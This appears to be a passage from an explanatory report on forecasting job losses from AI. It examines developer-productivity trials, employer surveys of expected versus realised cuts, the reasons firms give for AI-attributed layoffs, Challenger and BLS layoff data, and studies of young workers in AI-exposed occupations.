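That result was measured with early-2025 tools, and forecasters should not apply it to current ones. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the data alone are not enough to establish a speedup.

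METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI had begun to drop out of the study. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* nevertheless concludes that recent models speed developers up materially.

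Some evidence suggests that developers know where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an analyst writing as TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% for tasks that developers, before random assignment, had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR (2026) returned to asking people about AI's effects in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The survey separated speed from value, because people with AI also take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week appears to have saved a lot of time, but might not have built it without AI.

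According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, the median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Clawdbytes' *Measuring the self-reported impact of early 2026 AI on tech worker productivity* (2026) reports that respondents estimated that the gain in value had been about 1.3 times a year earlier and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR paid most of those who did, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented.

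Speed is the riskier of the two numbers to use in a job-loss forecast. A manager who hears "three times as fast" may conclude that a team of nine could become a team of three. That follows only if the team would have done all the same tasks without AI, the speedup covers the whole working day, and the developers' estimate is right. The trials give good reason to doubt the estimate, though their most recent evidence suggests that AI now does speed developers up, but by less than they think.

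### From expected cuts to reported cuts

McKinsey's survey comes closest to testing employers' forecasts about jobs, because Tinkoff and colleagues asked in 2025 what would happen over the next year and in 2026 what had happened. The table gives the share of respondents who chose each direction of change.

| AI's effect on total employment | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected in 2026 for the next year |
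|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

The *realisation ratio* is the number of job reductions that happened divided by the number that employers had expected for the same period. McKinsey's figures give a rough version of it:

*realisation ratio ≈ 14 / 32 ≈ 0.44*

For every 100 organisations that expected AI to shrink their workforce, about 44 reported that it had. If both samples were random, sampling error alone would put the ratio between about 0.38 and 0.50. Respondents seem to have expected too much change in both directions, since 13% expected AI to increase employment and only 8% reported an increase. Even so, more of them expected cuts in 2026 than in 2025.

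The most serious limit of the 0.44 ratio is that it counts organisations, not jobs. If 32 of 100 firms with 1,000 employees each expect to cut 5% of their staff, the expected loss is 1,600 jobs. If 14 firms then cut 5%, the loss is 700 jobs and the ratio is also 0.44 in jobs. If they cut 12%, the loss is 1,680 jobs and the ratio is 1.05. If they cut 3%, the ratio is 0.26. McKinsey's published shares are compatible with all three cases.

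The two samples also consist largely of different people. Tinkoff and colleagues partly address this, because the 552 people who responded in both years showed the same pattern. Even so, the ratio is not the probability that a firm expecting a cut will make one. Some of the 14% may have made cuts they had not expected, in which case fewer than 44% of the firms that expected cuts made them.

The periods don't match exactly either. Respondents made their forecasts in June and July 2025, and the second survey closed on June 8, 2026, a few weeks before the forecast year ended for most of them. The bands start at 3%, so a firm that cut 2% of its staff would probably have answered "little or no change". In both years, respondents decided for themselves which reductions were due to AI, so their answers depend on both why firms cut staff and how they explain the cuts.

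The ratio covers a single year and doesn't explain why the cuts fell short of forecasts. AI may have worked less well than managers hoped. Firms may also have been slow to install it or found it too expensive. One in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Postponed cuts count as unrealised, although they may still come. AI systems have become much more capable since the 2025 forecasts, so the ratio for the following year could be higher.

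Other surveys differ on how the job effects employers expect from AI compare with those they have already seen. S&P Global subtracts the share of businesses reporting that AI lowered employment from the share reporting that AI raised it. Its latest survey gives −5 points for the past year and −2 points for 2026, so these businesses expected a smaller net effect on jobs than they had already reported. McKinsey's respondents expected a much larger effect.

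Yotzov and colleagues provide another comparison, from employers' ordinary forecasts. In one of their panels, firms that predicted employment growth 10 points higher than other firms did had, on average, growth 4.7 points higher a year later. This slope of 0.47 is close to the realisation ratio of 0.44, but the similarity means little because the realisation ratio measures error in the average forecast. The slope shows that differences between firms shrink by about half when the results come in, which can happen even when the average forecast is exactly right.

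Despite these limits, the ratio is a better starting point than employers' own forecasts. Applied to the 39% who expect cuts by mid-2027, it suggests that about 17% will report them, or 15% to 20% if only sampling error matters. Applied to the CFOs' figure of 501,836 jobs, it gives about 220,000, though the ratio is based on numbers of organisations, not jobs. This is below the CFO Survey's confidence interval, which shows how little of the uncertainty that interval covers. A careful forecaster would treat 220,000 and 500,000 as two scenarios and leave some probability for a higher number.

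Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year, and the three-year forecasts that British executives made in early 2025 can be checked in early 2028. Respondents estimate the size of the change as well as its direction, so their answers should allow a better ratio, measured in jobs.

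## Finding out why employers adopt AI or cut staff

The realisation ratio shows how far cuts fall short of expectations, but not why a firm made them. Suppose the invented call centre loses a client that supplied 20% of its calls in the same month that it buys the AI system. It still cuts 70 of its 100 posts and names AI as the reason. The remaining calls would need 80 agents without AI, but the system resolves 40% of those calls, so the firm needs 48 agents and hires 18 back. The lasting loss is 52 posts, but AI accounts for only 32 of them. A forecaster who attributes all 52 to AI overstates its effect by more than half.

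An *AI-attributed cut* is a staff cut for which the employer names AI as a reason. Most of these cuts have one or more of five causes.

| Cause | Evidence that would show it | What to expect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Measured performance | The firm tested AI on the same work before cutting, and the cut is no larger than the result supports | Most of the posts stay gone |
| Expected performance | Managers talk about what AI will do, and the firm has no test on its own work or cuts more than its test supports | Some posts stay gone, depending on what AI turns out to do |
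| Money for AI spending | AI budgets rise as payroll falls, and the cuts hit teams that make little use of AI | The posts may stay gone, but AI is not doing the work |
| Investor or competitor pressure | The cut closely follows a rival's announcement, or managers present it mainly to investors | Depends on whether AI can do the work |
| Unrelated cause relabelled as AI | Sales are falling, a product is closing or the firm overhired | No displacement by AI |

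Job cuts made to fund AI spending are the easiest to misclassify. If a firm dismisses 1,000 people to pay for data centres, AI caused the dismissals, but no one has shown that AI can do their work. The cut counts as displacement only if AI later takes over the work. Pressure from investors or competitors mainly explains when a firm cuts jobs, so a forecaster who finds such pressure still has to ask what the firm has measured about AI's performance.

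### Cuts that run ahead of results

Davenport and Srinivasan's December 2025 survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries is the best-known evidence that firms cut staff before AI produces results. Press accounts of the survey disagree. According to the Return on AI Institute's press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), nearly 90% of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI. Bacudo's *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (2026) puts the figure at almost 60%. The detailed answers explain both figures. Low to moderate cuts (39%) and large cuts (21%) add up to 60%, and the 29% who were only hiring fewer people bring the total to 89%.

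Even the 60% includes planned cuts. Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading* describes more than 600 executives who had made layoffs, but the report's wording, quoted in HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, is "actual or planned headcount reductions".

The "thirty times" in the press release's title comes from dividing this 60%, which covers cuts of any size, by the 2% of organisations that had made large cuts because of AI already in use. Among large cuts alone, the ratio is 21% to 2%, or about ten to one. If each executive could choose only one answer, as the percentages suggest, then at most 11% had made any cut because of AI in use, and anticipatory cuts of any size were at least five times as common. Either ratio supports the main finding and is safer to quote than thirty.

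The survey is a poor guide to how common AI-related cuts are. In the same winter, more than 90% of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' panels said AI had not changed their headcount over three years. Planned cuts explain part of the difference. An executive asked about AI's effect may also leave out a cut the firm made before AI had any effect. Yotzov and colleagues' figure is the better measure of frequency because they checked who was answering.

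ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven't Realized Yet* names the survey's sponsor as Scaled Agile, which sells a system for reorganising firms around AI. The survey's main advice is to train staff and measure results, which would benefit Scaled Agile's customers. Among surveyed organisations that formally report AI's value to leaders or outsiders, 85% say they get a great deal of value from it, compared with 18% of those that put AI into production without assessing it. Firms with good results have more reason to report them, so the gap does not show that measuring produces value.

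Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, reports that the research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at firms with revenue of at least $1 billion. Among the firms that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions. The rate was almost the same at firms with high returns as at firms with small or negative ones.

If measured performance drove most cuts, firms with better results should have cut more often. But, like the realisation ratio, the comparison counts firms rather than jobs, so it would not show whether successful firms made deeper cuts. Helen Poitevin of Gartner described the cuts as small, one-time exercises, so a large difference in depth is less likely. The finding also does not show that cutting staff lowers returns. Some successful firms may have kept people because AI helped them win more business.

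### How claims about AI change managers' plans

The call centre's managers got their 70% from a vendor, and some vendors' claims are false. In January 2025 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors by saying its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers, when people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when, they alleged, workers in the Philippines completed nearly all of them. Both cases concern claims made to investors, so they don't show how often vendors mislead their customers, but they do show why a forecaster should ask how many people do the work of an automated service.

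Accurate information can also change what firms do. In June 2024 the economist Manuel Menkhoff ran an experiment inside a large survey of German firms. The registered plan, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), divided about 6,000 firms into three groups. One group read about studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, another learned how many firms in its industry used AI, and the third received no information. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports that the information raised managers' estimates of AI's potential, whether those estimates had been high or low, but left managers just as uncertain. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who answered the survey had a lot of say over decisions.

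Menkhoff's experiment shows that a short message can lead to a purchase months later. The message used documented findings, so the experiment does not show what an exaggerated sales pitch would do, but a manager who cannot check a vendor's figure might respond in the same way. Buying AI is not the same as cutting staff, and another German experiment suggests that the gap between the two is large.

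Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed German tax advisers and gave a random selection of them a federal research institute's estimates of how much of the work in their profession a computer could do. These exposure scores were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors, well above what most advisers had guessed. The advisers who were given the scores raised their own estimates, expected higher profits and planned more training. They did not change their plans to hire or dismiss staff, and online job adverts showed no change in their vacancies either.

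The reasons probably lie in the business itself. A fee schedule largely fixes what German tax advisers can charge, so a firm that works faster earns more by taking on more clients. Clerks have also been hard to find for years. A call centre whose clients pay for a fixed number of calls can't use the time it saves to handle more of them. The same change in belief about AI could therefore lead to growth in one industry and job cuts in another.

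News about AI can also reduce hiring without any AI taking over the work. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed about 2,000 British and American managers one of three two-minute videos. The video on AI's productivity gains had no significant average effect on their plans. The video on AI's potential to displace workers lowered managers' willingness to adopt AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations and their intentions to hire or keep staff by 0.2. Roughly 58% of the managers who saw it fell below the control group's average for staffing, where 50% would be expected if the video had no effect.

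Managers stated these intentions minutes after watching a video, and the intentions may fade. If they last, some firms will hire less because of AI without using more of it. A forecaster who sees vacancies fall in exposed occupations cannot assume that AI is doing the work that new hires would have done.

### Pressure from competitors

Managers also take cues from other firms. In late 2025 Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders*, asked 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries what share of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI. On average they guessed 14 percentage points too low. The half that were then told the true figures planned to put 10.1% of their investment into AI over the next year, against 8.3% for the other half. When a firm expected one percentage point more of its domestic competitors to invest in AI, its own planned AI share rose by 0.57 points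 as a result. The effect was larger in less concentrated markets, as one would expect if firms fear falling behind.

In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) report that a similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms raised plans to adopt robots but had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI. The two experiments may disagree because they measured different outcomes. A firm that already uses AI can spend more on it but cannot adopt it again. Neither experiment measured job cuts. Together they give reasonable evidence that competitors affect AI budgets, but only indirect evidence that competitors affect headcount.

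Competition could produce too many cuts even if every manager knew exactly what AI can do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a market with *N* identical firms. A task costs *w* when a person does it and *c* when AI does it, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and *k* sets how quickly the difficulty rises. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the market's products, and dismissed workers replace a share *η* of their lost wages from other sources. Each automated task therefore costs the market as a whole this much in sales:

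*ℓ = λ(1 − η)w*

The firm that automates the task keeps the whole saving, but it bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales, because the firms share the market equally. It keeps automating until the next task is no longer worth the trouble, which gives

*share of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k*

If the firms could bind themselves to a common rate, they would count the whole loss:

*share that would maximise their joint profit = (s − ℓ) / k*

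If a task costs $100 with a person and $30 with AI, *s* is $70. With *λ* = 0.5 and *η* = 0.3, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use as an illustration, *ℓ* is $35. If *k* is $100 and there are ten firms, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, but the firms would do best as a group at 35%. Automation adds about $6 of profit per task in the firm when all of them automate 35%, and about $1 when they all automate 66.5%. No firm gains by holding back alone, because its own best rate is the same whatever its rivals do. A firm with no competitors would stop at 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation corrects the excess. In this example, the tax would be $31.50 per automated task.

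The size of the effect depends heavily on *λ*, which would be low for a call centre because its agents buy very little from the companies whose calls they answer. If *λ* were 0.02 instead of 0.5, the gap between the two rates would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to about 1.3. The argument is stronger for an economy in which most industries automate at once, because workers spend most of their income within it. The basic model also holds output fixed, so lower costs never bring in new customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of their assumptions and still find excess automation, but they do not estimate its size from data.

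The model helps forecasters separate two meanings of "too many cuts". The call centre cut too many posts because its managers were wrong about what the system could do, and it had to refill 30 of them. In the model, the managers are right that AI can do the work, so the cuts last even though they harm firms collectively. Evidence of that collective harm is therefore no reason to expect firms to reverse the cuts.

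### What investors and staff make of the cuts

Investors are the other common source of pressure. The business professor Mark Ma and colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by U.S. public companies over five years. The main pattern they found is that announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts rise together (Ma, 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*). Ma argues that managers who have spent heavily on AI need to show a return, and cutting payroll is the quickest way to show one.

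The average share price reaction to the layoff announcements was close to zero, and more than half of the reactions were negative or negligible. Investor pressure could still have been a motive, since managers may have hoped for a gain that didn't come. A price can also stay flat because investors welcome the savings but see the layoffs as a sign of weak demand.

Ma's team also analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and became sharply more negative when a company announced AI layoffs. Firms whose staff viewed AI more favourably were more productive. Managers' optimism about AI, measured in about 10,000 transcripts of investor calls, was not significantly related to productivity.

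Ma concludes that layoffs undermine the gains they are supposed to deliver, because people who fear for their jobs use AI less well. This is plausible, but the causation could run the other way, since a struggling company is likely to have unhappy staff, low productivity and layoffs all at once. In HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*, 25% of reviewers who listed AI as a drawback also mentioned layoffs, a similar pattern with the same ambiguity. If Ma is right, a firm's own test can overstate what AI will do there after a large staff cut, because staff were still willing to help during the test.

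### Paying for AI and blaming AI

Some firms cut staff to pay for AI. Angelo notes that Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash, and Ma found companies that started laying people off before they invested. A forecaster can look for this motive in a company's accounts. If planned AI spending rises by $1 billion and the company cuts 5,000 posts that cost $200,000 each, the savings match the new spending, and the forecaster doesn't need to assume that AI does the work of 5,000 people. Such cuts depend on investment budgets, so they may stop when spending slows even if AI keeps improving.

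Other firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that this "AI washing" was happening alongside some real displacement, but that he did not know the proportions. He has a reason to play down job losses because OpenAI sells AI. The University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026) offers Meta as a possible example of AI washing. Meta was already closing its virtual-world platform Horizon, and the division that built it employed 15,000 people in January 2026. Without a list of the posts Meta cut, outsiders cannot tell how many were tied to Horizon.

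In a survey by the careers site Resume.org, 59% of U.S. hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because stakeholders receive it better than financial trouble. This suggests that the practice is common. Some of these managers may have acted for both reasons and so emphasised AI's role without inventing it. The survey is therefore better evidence that employers have an incentive to emphasise AI than of how many announcements are misleading.

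Tom's Hardware reports a finding by the research firm Forrester that companies announcing AI layoffs rarely had a mature AI system ready to fill the roles. This suggests that AI's measured performance didn't prompt the cuts, but it is equally consistent with employers cutting jobs in anticipation of AI and with AI washing. The article also reports Oxford Economics' argument that productivity would be rising faster if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. This is a good argument against mass displacement, but it only weakly challenges employers' claims that AI was behind the cuts they announced. The 55,000 or so U.S. job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2025 amount to roughly 0.03% of American workers. Even if AI had taken over all of those jobs, the gain would be too small to see in national productivity figures.

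Firms may also keep quiet about AI because of how staff react to AI layoffs. A company that replaces people with AI may prefer to call it restructuring, or to stop hiring and say nothing. Counts of AI-attributed cuts therefore omit some that AI caused, and a forecaster who only subtracts the cuts wrongly attributed to AI will underestimate job losses from AI.

### Block's layoffs

In February 2026 Block cut nearly half of its workforce of about 10,000, a decision that several causes could explain. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, Jack Dorsey said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary, which points to measured performance. Hoque and colleagues describe a bet on future AI, which points to expected performance. Dorsey also conceded that Block had overhired, which points to a cause unrelated to AI. Ma names Block as one of the companies whose share price jumped on the news,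 but the jump does not show that Dorsey cut staff to raise the price.

Statements alone cannot establish how much each reason contributed to the cuts, but other evidence could. Test results from before February showing that AI could do the work of the teams Block cut would support measured performance as a reason. Comparing Block's staff per dollar of revenue with its level before the pandemic, or with similar companies, would give a rough estimate of the overhiring. Job adverts for the same functions over the following year would show whether Block had cut more staff than AI could replace. Until such evidence is available, a forecaster should not record displacement as either nearly 5,000 posts or zero.

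Dorsey also predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, so anyone can check the prediction in February 2027.

### When cutting early makes sense

HRD quotes Davenport and Srinivasan's advice not to base workforce decisions on potential that AI has not yet proven. There is a reasonable case on the other side. A firm that waits until AI works still has to give notice, and it pays people it no longer needs until the notice runs out. Suppose notice lasts *n* months, and that undoing a mistaken cut costs *x* months' wages per post in recruitment, training and lost business. Let *q* be the probability that AI can do the work by the time people leave. Giving notice early saves *n* months' wages if AI is ready and costs *x* if it is not, so it pays on average when

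*q > x / (n + x)*

A longer notice period strengthens the case for acting before the evidence is in. US federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so with *n* = 2 and *x* = 6, the firm should be at least 75% sure. In Germany, the statutory notice for someone with 20 years' service is seven months, which lowers the threshold to 46%.

The realisation ratio of about 0.44 from McKinsey's surveys suggests that many firms do not meet the American threshold. The ratio is not the probability that AI will be ready at any particular firm, but if *q* were that low and notice lasted two months, cutting early would pay only if undoing a mistake cost less than about 1.6 months' wages per post. Notice periods also don't explain where employers expect cuts. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, American executives expected much larger cuts than German ones, even though American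 firms can usually dismiss people faster. Strong job protection might discourage German firms from cutting at all, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Staff turnover is a better reason to act early, but mainly by freezing recruitment. If 30 of the call centre's 100 agents leave each year, and the firm expects to need 30 fewer a year from now, it can stop hiring today. It avoids training people for jobs that may last only a few months, and it can start recruiting again if AI performs worse than expected. Firms that act early for this reason would be expected mostly to slow their hiring or make small cuts. Most of Davenport and Srinivasan's respondents fit that description, but the 21% whose firms have made or planned large cuts do not, unless their turnover is very high.

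The speed of AI progress matters most, and it differs widely between kinds of work. If the call centre's system improves only as fast as AI has on written tasks, cutting staff to match the vendor's 70% would be years early, and no notice period is that long. On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, the best score more than doubled between July and November 2026. If AI improved that fast at a firm's own work, the firm could sensibly give notice now for a system that will be ready in the spring. To know which trend applies, the firm needs at least two dated tests of AI on its own work, and a forecaster can ask to see them.

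## Checking announced AI layoffs against employment data

Forecasters seldom see a firm's own tests of AI, so many start from the reasons employers give publicly for cutting jobs. In the United States, the usual source is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Every month it totals the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and stated reason.

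Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026) divides the 1,206,374 job cuts of 2025 among 28 headings. The figures under the headings add up exactly to the total, so each cut is counted under only one heading, even if the employer gave several reasons. When a company such as Block mentions both AI and overhiring, someone has to choose a heading or split the number. "Artificial Intelligence" has been a heading since 2023 and had 54,836 cuts in 2025. Another 20,219 were listed under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", and including them would raise the year's AI figure by 37%. A further 21,918 had no stated reason. The count is based on the reasons employers give and doesn't independently measure what drove each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out.

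Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). The Chinese financial site CFi.CN gives the report's AI figures in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |
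| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| Since 2023 | 214,218 | 3,381,919 | 6% |

AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled in a year, but the number of cuts attributed to AI grew only by a factor of 2.6. The share grew faster because total announced cuts fell by 41%. That drop was largely due to heavy federal job cuts in early 2025, which had raised the earlier total. Excluding government, announced cuts fell by about 22%. The number of AI-attributed cuts is therefore a better figure to follow than the share.

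Even that number varies widely. Employers blamed AI for 112,713 cuts from January to July, only 8,688 from August to October, and 20,992 in November. Multiplying October's or November's figure by twelve would not give a sensible annual forecast, because October's gives fewer than 16,000 cuts and November's gives about 252,000.

### Official layoffs and payrolls

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every month about openings, hires and departures. It counted 1.567 million layoffs and discharges in October 2026 (Carter, 2026, *Job Market*). That is 1% of jobs, which *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) describes as near historic lows. At that pace, employers would have made about 17.2 million layoffs from January to November, and the 142,393 cuts they blamed on AI would equal 0.8% of them. The comparison is loose because the Bureau counts layoffs that took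 place, including those of seasonal and temporary staff, while Challenger counts planned cuts.

Payroll totals are less useful as a check because they give only the net change in jobs, after all hires and departures. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. This doesn't confirm Challenger's figures, released a day earlier, because an employer that announces a cut in November usually makes it later. The largest losses were also in leisure and hospitality (31,000), transportation and warehousing (13,000) and government (12,000). Unemployment fell to 4.0% in the same month because about 178,000 people left the labour force.

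The AI-attributed cuts, which average about 13,000 a month in 2026, are also too small to find in these totals. Monthly changes in payrolls ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*. When the Bureau revised its figures for September and October, it removed 78,000 jobs, or 39,000 a month, which is three times the monthly average of AI-attributed cuts.

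Other official figures make a wave of layoffs unlikely. In the week of Challenger's report, new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969 (24/7 Wall St., *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI*, 2026). Employers added 86,000 jobs a month in 2026 through October, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025 (ABC News, *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October*, 2026). Openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the fields where AI can do the most. However, the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%, and layoff figures don't capture hires that firms decide not to make.

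Workers report far more AI layoffs than employers do. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 160 million Americans are employed, so 3% would be 4.8 million people, more than twenty times Challenger's total for the same years. Some of the difference comes from small firms that lay people off without announcing it. But workers often can't know why they lost a job, and rare events are hard to measure with surveys. If 2% of workers wrongly answered yes, they would account for two thirds of the 3%.

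### Procter & Gamble's plan to 2030

In November 2026 the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) said it would cut its product-supply workforce, the people who make and ship its goods, by 20% to 30% by 2030. Challenger's published tables don't list companies, but consumer products firms announced 16,807 cuts that month, the most since at least 2012. The figure for Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. P&G's plan therefore probably accounts for a large part of November's 20,992 AI-attributed cuts.

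Suppose, for illustration, that P&G's plan accounts for 14,000 of the job cuts attributed to AI in November 2026. That would average about 290 jobs a month over the 49 months to the end of 2030, but the count includes all of them in November. Without the plan, the month's AI figure would be about 7,000. P&G gave a range and has not made a final decision, so any single number is a guess.

The plan may involve few layoffs. If 5% of P&G's product-supply staff leave each year and the company replaces none of them, that workforce will be almost a fifth smaller after four years without any dismissals. Some of the jobs may also be outside the United States. P&G has factories in many countries, and Challenger lists a cut under either the place of the layoff or the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. Cutting a job at a factory abroad would not reduce US payrolls, even if Challenger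 lists it under Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters.

P&G could also drop the plan before 2030. Challenger does not seem to remove cuts that employers later abandon. It first published a total of 71,321 for November 2025, and Blumenfeld gives the same total a year later. The 214,218 since 2023 is therefore a total of planned cuts, and it doesn't measure how many of those jobs have gone.

It is even harder to establish whether AI is the true reason for the cuts. P&G's product supply covers factories and warehouses, where companies have been installing machines for decades, so some of its savings may come from ordinary robots. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, also grouped AI with automation, saying that consumer goods makers and insurers were "tying AI and automation to long-term plans" (*November layoffs highest in years, report says*, Inland News Today,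 2026). Other employers may be AI washing, which means blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons, or may have replaced people with AI and said nothing.

All but the last two of these problems make the count too high as a measure of current US job losses. The largest omission makes it too low, because Challenger counts cuts but not vacancies that firms decided not to advertise. A forecaster can account for timing by listing each large plan separately, with its end date, and recording displacement only as the firm's headcount falls. Measuring the missing hires requires different data.

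### Young workers in exposed occupations

Economists look for missing hires by comparing occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones. The most influential study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in all. It ranks occupations by exposure score, divides them into five groups, and compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

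For workers of all ages they found no widespread displacement. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25 the picture was different. Employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the first number had kept pace with the second, it would be 1.10 times its old level instead of 0.89, which gives

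*shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%*

The same measure was 15% in July 2025, so the gap has widened. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a public dashboard that Stanford updates monthly.

The 19% shortfall compares young workers' employment in exposed occupations with their employment in the rest, so it isn't the share of their jobs that AI has destroyed. Suppose there are 100 young workers in each group. If 10 move from call centres to shops, the groups become 90 and 110, and the shortfall is 18% although everybody is still working. Young workers' total employment in the ADP sample was only about 2% below its 2022 level. They did fall behind older groups, whose employment grew by as much as 11%. But a forecaster who multiplied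 19% by the number of young people in exposed jobs would probably overstate how many are out of work.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that their result is descriptive and does not measure what AI caused. More and less exposed occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education, which could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is hurting them because it is good at what universities teach. They also changed their headline measure. Earlier versions led with estimates of 13% and later 16%, which adjusted for each firm's overall fortunes. They report that after they improved how they match job titles to occupations, those estimates still pointed the same way but became more sensitive to modelling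 choices.

Three findings support the case for AI as a cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains even without technology firms and computer occupations. The falls are also concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to have a task done for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. High interest rates or remote working would not obviously produce that pattern.

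### Why other studies find less

In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, measured how fast the mix of occupations across the whole workforce had changed since ChatGPT's release. It had changed only slightly faster than in the years after personal computers and the internet arrived, and part of the change had begun before ChatGPT. They found no discernible disruption, which agrees with the Stanford team's result for all ages. However, an effect on young workers alone would barely change the Yale measure. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation and their number is 19% lower than it would have been, the occupation as a whole is only 1.5% smaller.

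In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reported results that fit both. They rated occupations' exposure to AI by what it could do and by what people use Claude for at work, then looked at household survey data. Unemployment had not systematically risen among the most exposed workers since late 2022. But people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than before to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that only just reached statistical significance. Because these data don't come from ADP, the Stanford result is less likely to be only a quirk of ADP's clients. Anthropic sells AI, but it is hard to say which answer would suit it better.

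Fairlie and Wu (2026) ran a harder test in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the same kind of household survey to study recent graduates in June to August 2026, when graduates were entering the job market and employers were using AI more than ever. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but are not searching for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase for 2026.

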